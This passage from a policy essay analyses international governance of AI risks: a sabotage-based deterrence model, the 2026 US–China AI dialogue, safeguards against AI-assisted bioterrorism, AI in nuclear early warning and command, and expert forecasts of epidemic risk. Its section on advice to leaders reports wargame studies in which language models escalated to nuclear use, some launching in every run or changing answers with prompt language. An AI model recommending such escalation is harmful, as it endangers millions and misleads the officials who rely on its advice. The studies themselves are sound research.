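But the rival has to be willing to attack. With winning worth 2 and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a rival that does nothing can expect 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36. If an attack restores mutual restraint 60 per cent of the time and otherwise changes nothing, it is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.74, leaving aside the chance that it starts a war. Attacking is then better unless the chance of a ruinous war is above about 52 per cent. If losing the race is worth 0.5 instead of 0, that threshold falls to 19 per cent. The threat is much more believable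 when the rival thinks that losing would be about as bad as annihilation.

One objection is that a bid for AI dominance, unlike a nuclear attack, is hard to recognise, because a data centre used for it looks much like any other large one. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to declare in advance how they would respond to specific steps, and to give each other some view into their data centres. This would help, though a government might hesitate to share what is in effect a list of targets. It could also respond to the threat by hiding its projects or moving them underground, which would make verification harder.

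Escalation is the greater danger. Bombing a building inside a nuclear-armed country is an act of war, whatever the building is for. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing data centres far from cities, which would reduce the deaths from a strike but might also make a strike more tempting. Sabotage may also only delay a state, which can keep copies of its software elsewhere and start again. A defender of the idea can reply that a delay is enough if it erases the lead, because that removes the reason to race. The attacker would have to repeat the sabotage whenever the lead returned.

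Sabotage would do little to keep AI-enabled weapons from terrorists, because once a developer has published a model's weights, there is no project left to disable. Hendrycks and colleagues treat terrorism separately, under nonproliferation, and propose tracking AI chips, protecting model weights from theft and encouraging companies to block malicious use.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

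On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that controls on chip exports stayed out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry described the AI part of that round of trade talks as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). (Under President Biden, officials had met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in 2024.)

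Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. According to China's account of the talks, described by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump that the two sides can jointly prevent the misuse of AI. At the end of the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

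The announcement didn't make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In mid-November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

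A channel for warning rival states about AI accidents is useful only if they have agreed on what to report. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification, which specifies what kind of nuclear accident a state should report and which facts to include. Without such a rule, a government that has just lost control of a dangerous model has a strong incentive to keep quiet. The other side also has to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

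The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of good practice on testing advanced models before release. It also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent reported one result, an agreement that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His account there mentions neither a separate session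 of the AI dialogue nor a working incident channel, and it is unclear whether either existed by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. After the meeting, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Both actions fit a government that thinks it is ahead and puts a high value on winning.

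Very little has changed by the four tests for a regime. Two governments have agreed to talk, but they have no common rules, checks or penalties. The dialogue could still affect the quantities in the model. If officials compared test results, their estimates of the danger might move closer together, and a working channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Neither the comparison nor the channel would show whether the other side was cheating.

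### A narrower agreement about terrorists

Three weeks before Bessent made his proposal, Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismissed calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". Lewis argues that the parties to an agreement would need to see the same threat, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis, and agree that it needs addressing. They would also need to be few, because every additional country makes a deal harder. Lewis found China and Russia unwilling to discuss the risks of AI seriously, and warned that China might negotiate only to slow the United States down. In earlier arms talks, he writes, China was careful to propose limits that covered American weapons and not its own.

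The September announcement partly answers the charge of unwillingness, though agreeing to a dialogue is much less than accepting limits. Lewis is less convincing when he plays down the weapons themselves. He writes that nobody has used one except in incidents involving a salad bar and a subway car, which leaves out the anthrax letters of 2001 and Japan's attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War. He is right that the weapons may infect the attacker, but this risk restrains governments more than it restrains someone who wants a pandemic.

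Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all nations have an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI. Rivals have acted on this kind of interest before. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. In September 2026, according to ABC News, the United States welcomed new Chinese export controls on two chemicals used to make fentanyl, a drug that kills mainly Americans.

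Much of the pessimism about AI agreements concerns the race for the most powerful systems. Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions and rates it less favourable for coordination on most of them. The ratings are qualitative and come from one author, but they are reasonable. Several look different if the agreement covers only safeguards against terrorist misuse. In this table, the second and third columns follow Dasdan, and the last is a judgement.

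| Dimension | Earlier weapons | The AI race | Safeguards against terrorist misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited for chemical and biological, high for nuclear | Extreme, both military and economic | Small, since a state gains little when terrorists can use its models |
| Verification | Possible for chemical plants and nuclear material, absent for biology | Difficult, though large computing sites are partly visible | Fairly easy for published models, which anyone can download and test |
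| Reputation | Strong taboo, except for nuclear weapons | Leading brings prestige | Helping terrorists brings disgrace |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate to very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying | The same, so the agreement must cover every capable developer |
| Time to agree | Decades, and only after someone had used the weapons | Possibly much less | Possibly much less |

A rival would soon notice if a Chinese or American company published a dangerous model, but by then nobody could take it back. Verification and penalties could therefore only deter later releases.

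Righetti's estimates give a rough idea of what such an agreement would be worth. They put the added deaths from AI-enabled epidemics at about 12,000 a year worldwide. Spread evenly by population, that is about 500 in the United States and 2,000 in China. At Righetti's $8.75 million per life, preventing them would be worth about $4 billion a year to the United States and $18 billion to China. (With the lower rates of attempt in Righetti's appendix, both figures are about a seventh as large.)

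Now suppose that both countries have models that could help an attacker, and that no other country does. If only one applies safeguards, attackers use the other's models and the safeguards achieve almost nothing. If both apply them, each gets the full benefit. So each should want safeguards as long as the other has them and their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. In this situation, called a trust dilemma, neither country gains by cheating while the other complies, so reassurance that the other will comply could be enough for both to keep an agreement.

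Whether China would accept a limit on open weights depends on the cost, which would fall unevenly. The leading American companies would lose little, because they mostly keep their best models closed for commercial reasons, whereas Chinese companies compete by publishing theirs. Beijing could see such a limit as the kind of proposal that Lewis accuses China of making, one that covers only the other side's weapons. On these figures, China would do better to refuse if the limit cost it more than $18 billion a year. The United States could offer something in return, most obviously access to chips, which it kept out of the September talks and restricted further in November.

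A joint programme to test models for weapons-related abilities before release would require less of both countries. China wouldn't have to stop publishing weights, the United States wouldn't have to sell chips, and the programme fits what Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover. It wouldn't stop anyone from releasing a model that failed the tests, but two governments that had seen the same results would find it harder to disagree about how dangerous the model was. That would help meet Lewis's first condition for an agreement, which is that they see the same threat.

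## AI in nuclear command and in crises

Joint tests of AI models would do nothing about the nuclear weapons that governments already own. Nine states have about 12,000 warheads, and the United States and Russia could each launch hundreds within minutes. Anyone building a first weapon would still have to obtain fissile material. Bajema and Zarka titled their chapter on nuclear weapons "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". AI is therefore more likely to affect whether an existing weapon is used than whether somebody new builds one.

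### Early warning

Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars then follow the missile. It takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia and may take less than 15 from a nearby submarine. After officers check the warning, a president who wants to fire back before the missiles land may have only a few minutes to decide.

Nuclear warning systems have produced serious false alarms. In 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a training program had got into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

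AI could prevent some false alarms by comparing satellite, radar and other data faster than a crew can. But nobody has a recording of a real nuclear attack to train it on, so developers have to use simulations. The designers of those simulations may overlook causes of false alarms, such as sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Even a very good warning system would produce mostly false alarms, as in the search for secret weapons laboratories. Suppose the yearly chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 10,000, and the system never misses one but raises a serious false alarm once every ten years. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. If AI cut false alarms to one a century, about one alarm in 100 would be real.

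Even if AI makes false alarms rarer, it could raise the risk of a mistaken launch if leaders become more likely to act on the alarms that remain. The yearly chance of a mistaken launch is the rate of false alarms multiplied by the chance that a leader acts on one. With one false alarm in ten years and a 0.1 per cent chance of a leader acting on it, the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer but leaders become 20 times more likely to act on each one, the risk doubles to 1 in 5,000.

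Soldiers have trusted automated warnings too much before. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook one British and one American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. A Pentagon panel found that the crews had learned to trust the software.

### Communications

Nuclear orders travel through cables, radios, satellites and aircraft. AI can help defenders notice an intruder in these networks or find a working route when part of a network fails. It can also help an attacker find flaws in the software or fake a leader's voice. Such interference is more dangerous in a crisis, when a leader who loses contact with a missile base can't easily tell a broken link from the start of an attack.

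Governments may also automate nuclear command because they fear losing contact with their forces. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership, although as far as outsiders know, it left the last step to officers in a bunker. Such a system can give leaders less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, because they know the country could still retaliate after an attack. But it could also malfunction, and modern AI would make it easier to remove the officers.

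### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

States hide some of their missiles on submarines and trucks so that no enemy can destroy them all at once. Finding them used to be very hard. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition flew many missions against Iraq's mobile missile launchers and could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed any. There are many more satellites now, and AI can search their images far faster than human analysts. Submarines are harder to find than trucks because light and radio waves don't travel far through seawater, but AI can pick out faint patterns in sonar data.

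Small arsenals are the most exposed. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers and an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. If better tracking raises the figure for each launcher to 95 per cent, the chance of destroying them all is 36 per cent. A country with 200 launchers would still expect to have ten left. (The calculation assumes that the launchers survive or fail independently. One good decoy could save several at once.)

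The owner of the 20 launchers may react long before anyone reaches 95 per cent, because it can't observe how well its rival's tracking works. It could build more missiles, let local commanders fire them, or plan to launch as soon as a warning arrives. The last two make a mistake more likely to end in nuclear war. Better tracking could also help each side check that the other is keeping to an agreed number of missiles.

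### Advice to leaders

Language models are most likely to influence a nuclear decision through the staff who prepare a leader's briefing. A model could summarise intelligence in minutes, look for innocent explanations of a worrying movement, or suggest options the staff had missed. This might give the leader more time to decide. But agencies that use the same model could all make the same mistake and appear to confirm one another.

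The first well-known experiment on how models behave in such a role came out in 2024. Researchers at Georgia Tech, Stanford and Northeastern had language models, including GPT-4, run eight invented countries in a simulated world. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are now very old, but three studies from 2026 cover newer ones.

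| Study | Models | Size | How often the models chose nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | 3 | 21 games, 329 turns | Tactical use in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | About 380,000 answers | A nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8–23% of answers about crises, depending on the model; use alone in under 2% |
| Touchent | 9 | 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language | From 0 to 100% of runs in English, depending on model and scenario |

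Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer than the use of tactical (battlefield) weapons. It occurred three times, and only once by choice. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

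Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical weapons. It used them in 17 per cent of its appearances in open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Still, a model that looks restrained in tests without a deadline may be a poor choice for a job that requires decisions within minutes.

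Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, used separate multiple-choice questions instead of a long game. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some runs and a non-nuclear option on others. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

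Payne's 95 per cent is the share of games with nuclear use, while Jensen and colleagues' 2 per cent is the share of individual decisions, so the results are closer than they look. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions in total by both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models were playing to win against an opponent that kept escalating.

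In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) used a more extreme set-up, in which the model advised a nuclear-armed country whose enemy had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. A launch won the game at once. Touchent's instructions told the model that the leadership expected to win and didn't mention deaths. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, even when its side was already winning. The same model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions.

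Small changes in wording also had large effects. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write all analysis in English raised the launch rate to 93 per cent.

### Why the simulations don't predict what governments would do

Unlike a language model in a wargame, a president who orders a nuclear strike may die in the retaliation, along with everyone they know. Real leaders also hear from advisers, generals and allies who may disagree, and they can usually wait, offer a private deal or ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues tested how much a fixed list of options affected models' answers by letting the models reject every option. On arms control, the models did this in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed conditional cooperation,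 which the original list hadn't allowed.

None of the three studies gave the same scenarios to people. An earlier experiment on a crisis between the United States and China compared models with national-security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive, but it included no nuclear options. History doesn't provide a comparison either, because no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but also that people's restraint may be weaker than it looks, because the only crises we can study ended without nuclear use.

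The rates in the table are therefore almost useless for estimating the chance of a nuclear war. The inconsistency is more informative because it would matter in an ordinary briefing. An officer who asks a model once, in one language, cannot know whether another run would have recommended the opposite.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months beforehand, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the joint statement was not a formal agreement.

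The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen covers more kinds of decisions but may require less human control. Bessent said humans should "always be involved", according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Involvement is weaker than control, since someone who merely approves a machine's choice is involved in it. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

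Most nuclear powers have resisted turning such promises into common rules. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The other nuclear-armed states abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). Four of the six had already promised human control, so they presumably objected to other countries writing the rule or to other parts of the text.

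The United States and Russia had also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In February 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, but the United States and China did not, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026). No legally binding rule requires humans to make nuclear decisions, though the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an international expert panel set up by the Netherlands, has called for one.

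### Arms limits at the end of 2026

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, though Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier and inspections had stopped before that. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. That period ended in August.

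Trump rejected Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, and the United States is still not negotiating with Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio wants any new arrangement to include China.

Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, but doesn't mention AI. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, and that Putin said the declaration would not force countries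 to comply. The Arms Control Association calls the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient". It points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but deadlock at its May review conference prevented members from using the meeting to make progress on AI. During the conference, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argued that a new US–Chinese statement on human control could build on a consensus emerging there.

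### What each regime would change

| Source of danger | Joint limits and crisis lines | Pledges by some states | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | States announce launches in advance and can telephone about an alarm | Some states require people to check every alarm | Each state decides alone how far to trust its software |
| Broken communications | States agree not to attack each other's command networks | Some states promise restraint that rivals may not believe | A failure in a crisis may look like an attack |
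| Fear of a disarming strike | Limits on the missiles that could carry one out | Little relief, because the feared rival may be outside | Pressure to build more and to fire early |
| Unreliable advice | Shared standards for testing models | Some states test their own | Nobody outside knows what leaders rely on |

In nuclear command, pledges by a few states can do more than rules on AI models that cover only a few companies, because preventing a mistaken launch in one country doesn't make one more likely in another. If two rivals each have a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of launching by mistake and one halves its risk, the total falls by a quarter even if the other changes nothing. Pledges help much less against a state's fear of a first strike, because that fear depends on what its rival can do.

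A promise of human control is also almost impossible to verify. No nuclear power will let foreigners inspect its command software, and any that did could change it the day after they left. Even if a state keeps its promise, human control may mean little when the person has two minutes and sees only one recommendation. American policy in 2022 was broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it promised a human role both in the president's decision and in actions critical to informing it, including early warning and advice.

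Governance of AI in nuclear command is absent by the four tests, because nobody checks the pledges and a breach has no predictable consequences. The same has been true of American and Russian long-range forces since February. Some older arrangements didn't depend on New START, including the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 and a 1988 agreement to give notice of long-range missile launches. The new channel for AI incidents could add to them if the United States and China decide what it is for.

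Missiles are easier to verify than software because satellites and inspectors can count them. The Arms Control Association proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate. In May, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, urged President Trump to reaffirm human control and let American and Chinese experts discuss AI in nuclear operations. The experts could start with how a warning gets from the radar to the president. In 1995, a Russian radar crew mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the crew.

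## How the three regimes change the likely scale of harm

Nobody has published estimates of the risk from all four kinds of weapon under coordinated, partial and absent governance. The closest available estimates, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, cover only the risk of a human-caused epidemic.

### What forecasters expect with and without safeguards

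The institute ran its survey between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. It asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. Of the experts, 78 per cent had a doctorate, and 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents first gave a baseline forecast, then repeated it for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular ability, and for different responses by companies and governments.

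| Assumption | Experts' median yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same ability, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

In the last row, AI companies protect their models against jailbreaking, and frontier developers have to keep their weights closed. Major economies also require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Even in this safe case, smaller countries could have no screening law. The experts evidently thought these gaps would do little harm, which makes sense because most DNA sellers are in a few jurisdictions. The rule on weights is much further from present practice, because it would stop Chinese companies from publishing their best models.

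Most of the experts expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 could already match the top team of virologists. This was the ability they had linked to a risk of 1.5 per cent.

Taken literally, their answers imply that the risk has been about 1.5 per cent a year since then. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed 77 forecasters in connection with Active Site's laboratory trial, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The question was also slightly broader, since an outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage counted too. Perhaps the second panel was more sceptical from the start, or perhaps people revise their forecasts less than they say they will. TIME reported that the institute planned to survey the original experts again, which would help to settle this.

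The second panel also disagreed widely. A quarter of its members put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, a gap of at least 200-fold. After they learned how little AI had helped novices in the trial, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their forecast and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 per cent. But when they imagined a future trial in which half the participants with AI completed the core tasks, their median was 1.3 per cent, close to the first survey's 1.25 per cent for a similar assumption.

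In the 2025 trial, about 5 per cent of the people with AI finished, far fewer than half. The panel expected 7 per cent to finish in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. If AI remains that unhelpful in the laboratory, rules on AI models will make little difference to this risk, because AI will add little to it. But forecasters have underestimated AI before, and if they have done so again, the larger figures are the ones to plan for.

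### An illustration of the three regimes

Suppose AI can help half of non-experts make an influenza virus. As a rough comparison, the survey's medians put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent under absent governance and 0.4 per cent under coordinated governance. If partial governance loses 70 per cent of the protection full control would give (a leakage of 0.7), its yearly risk is 0.4 + 0.7 × (1.25 − 0.4), or about 1.0 per cent.

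| Regime | Yearly chance of an epidemic killing over 100,000 | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 1.25% | 12% |
| Partial | 1.0% | 10% |
| Coordinated | 0.4% | 4% |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The figure for absent governance is probably too low, because the experts were forecasting for a world that already had some voluntary screening and company safeguards. Coordinated governance might do worse than 0.4 per cent if governments adopted the rules but enforced them badly. The result for partial governance depends almost entirely on the leakage of 0.7, which is an assumption.

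### Why partial governance need not lie midway

The midpoint between the figures for coordinated and absent governance is 0.83 per cent. The partial regime in the table does worse than that because attackers look for gaps, but another partial regime could do much better.

An attacker who relies on AI needs both a helpful model and the materials. Suppose that full control of either one would be enough to remove the added risk. Under partial governance, the attacker then has to find a gap in both, and if finding one gap doesn't make it easier to find the other, the two leakages multiply:

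combined leakage = leakage from AI models × leakage from materials

In the earlier illustrations, leakage from AI models is 0.84 when open-weight models trail the leaders by three months. In the screening model, leakage is about 0.81 when 30 per cent of DNA sellers screen. The product is 0.68, close to the 0.7 assumed above.

| Lag of open-weight models | Share of DNA sellers that screen | Combined leakage | Yearly risk |
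|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30% | 0.68 | 0.98% |
| 3 months | 50% | 0.55 | 0.86% |
| 3 months | 80% | 0.26 | 0.62% |
| 12 months | 80% | 0.16 | 0.53% |

All four rows describe partial governance. Raising the share of sellers that screen from 30 to 80 per cent removes about 0.36 percentage points of risk, even though the AI models leak as much as before. Then lengthening the lag to a year removes only another 0.09 points. A government that can't persuade its rivals to close their models can therefore get most of the benefit of coordination, provided enough countries regulate DNA sales.

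Multiplying the two leakage figures understates the risk, because someone resourceful enough to find one gap is more likely than average to find the other. In the worst case, everyone who can get past the better control can also get past the worse one, so the combined leakage equals the smaller figure. The risk then rises to 1.1 per cent in the first row but only to 0.66 per cent in the third, which makes one strong control more dependable than two weak ones.

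### How large an epidemic becomes

All of these figures are for epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, and some of those epidemics would kill far more. Forecasters disagree most about outcomes above 10 million deaths, the top of Righetti's range.

In 2022 the institute held a forecasting tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of them specialists in biological risk. One question was whether an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the superforecasters' median was 0.8 per cent and the specialists' was 3 per cent. For human extinction, the medians were 0.01 and 1 per cent, so a fourfold disagreement had become a hundredfold one. (Only seven specialists answered the final survey, so one or two pessimists could have shifted their median a long way.)

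*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) expresses two sets of forecasts as a person's yearly chance of dying in an engineered pandemic. That chance roughly doubles to 0.0041 per cent around 2038 in one set, and rises about sixfold to 0.046 per cent around 2037 in the other. In a world of eight billion people, that means about 330,000 or 3.7 million expected deaths a year. Righetti's estimate for lone attackers with AI is 14,000. Much of the gap probably comes from states, organised groups and very large pandemics, which Righetti's model excludes or gives little weight.

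A regime could therefore save a great many lives without preventing a single attack, if it kept outbreaks from becoming enormous.

Epidemics grow exponentially at first, so detecting them early is extremely valuable. If cases double every week, a government that notices an outbreak four weeks sooner faces a sixteenth as many cases. It may still be able to trace 500 cases and everyone they met, but it would have no hope of doing so with 8,000.

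If each infected person infects three others, health measures have to prevent more than two thirds of infections (1 − 1/3) before the epidemic starts to shrink. When they prevent 60 per cent, each case still leads to 1.2 more. When they prevent 70 per cent, each leads to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. A modest improvement can therefore make much more difference near that threshold than far from it. A country that crosses the threshold alone will keep importing cases from those that haven't.

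IFP points out that the Covid vaccination campaign was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. It expects the response to an attack in the near future to be much like the response to Covid, with lockdowns until vaccines and treatments reached one population after another. FP Analytics (2024) thinks that applying AI to biotechnology could lead to far fewer deaths in the next pandemic, or vastly more. Faster vaccine design would help, but countries would still need factories to make the vaccines and people willing to take them.

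The threat of punishment is more credible when investigators can trace an outbreak to its source. This deters states, which have something to lose, much more than attackers who expect to die. A wrong attribution could be very dangerous, because a government that blames a rival for a natural outbreak may retaliate. Investigators need samples from the country where the outbreak started, and other countries have to believe their findings. Rival powers have little reason to share samples or trust the findings.

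Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) combine these measures into a strategy for the United States in *Deterrence by Resilience*. They reason that an attacker has less to gain if the target can recover quickly, and more to fear if investigators can trace the attack. This should deter only attackers who want a particular result. Those who only want mass death may still attack, though a resilient country would lose fewer people.

 

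### How far the response depends on cooperation

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 to cooperate more closely in the next pandemic, but it isn't in force. It can't take effect without an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the resulting vaccines, according to The Star's *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (2026). Countries that report a new disease and hand over samples have long wanted some assurance that they will get those vaccines, and after Covid they have good reason to ask for it.

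In May 2026 the WHO's members extended the talks on the Pandemic Agreement's annex. In November they reaffirmed that they would finish it in time for their assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The United States, which has more money and vaccine expertise than any other country, left the WHO in January 2026.

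A simple example shows what patchy surveillance costs. Suppose countries with good surveillance notice an outbreak after three weeks and the others after seven, and cases double weekly. An outbreak that starts in a poorly monitored country is then 16 times larger when someone notices it. If half of all outbreaks start in such countries, the average outbreak is 8.5 times larger on discovery than it would be with good surveillance everywhere, exactly midway between 1 and 16. But an attacker who deliberately started an outbreak where nobody was looking would get the full factor of 16. (In practice the gap would be smaller, because travellers would carry the disease to countries that test for it.)

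Partial governance can protect against natural outbreaks and accidents in proportion to its coverage, but it protects much less against attackers who can choose where to strike.

### Accidents in more laboratories

Outbreaks can start by accident. In 2004, workers at a Beijing laboratory caught the SARS virus and passed it on; nine people fell ill and one died. The influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 after a two-decade absence spread around the world, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

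GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, argues that policymakers have focused on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. AI is likely to increase the amount of biological work and the number of people doing it. Some will be hobbyists, newcomers or poorly funded laboratories working at the edge of the usual safety rules, and they may not know what they are handling.

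New laboratories can add more risk than their number suggests. Suppose AI leads to 20 per cent more laboratories doing hazardous work, and each new laboratory has three times as many accidents as an existing one. Total accidents then rise by 60 per cent (0.2 × 3), even though the accident rate at existing laboratories hasn't changed.

Automation could raise or lower the risk. Robots can't catch a virus and spread it outside the laboratory. But NTI's *Risky Business* warns that AI may run fully automated research within a decade, and that such laboratories will need safeguards built into their design because there may be no human present to notice harmful work.

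Sudarshan and Hersman want developers to require evidence of good safety practice before giving anyone access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities. They also propose a central register of accidents and near misses, and physical containment standards for automated laboratories, including rules for when an experiment must stop for review. Insurers and funders could also ask about safety. Several of these measures would also make it harder to hide deliberate misuse.

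A country can adopt most of this alone and benefit at once, because preventing an accident in one laboratory doesn't make one more likely in another. But strict rules might push risky experiments to countries with weaker rules, which would cancel some of the benefit.

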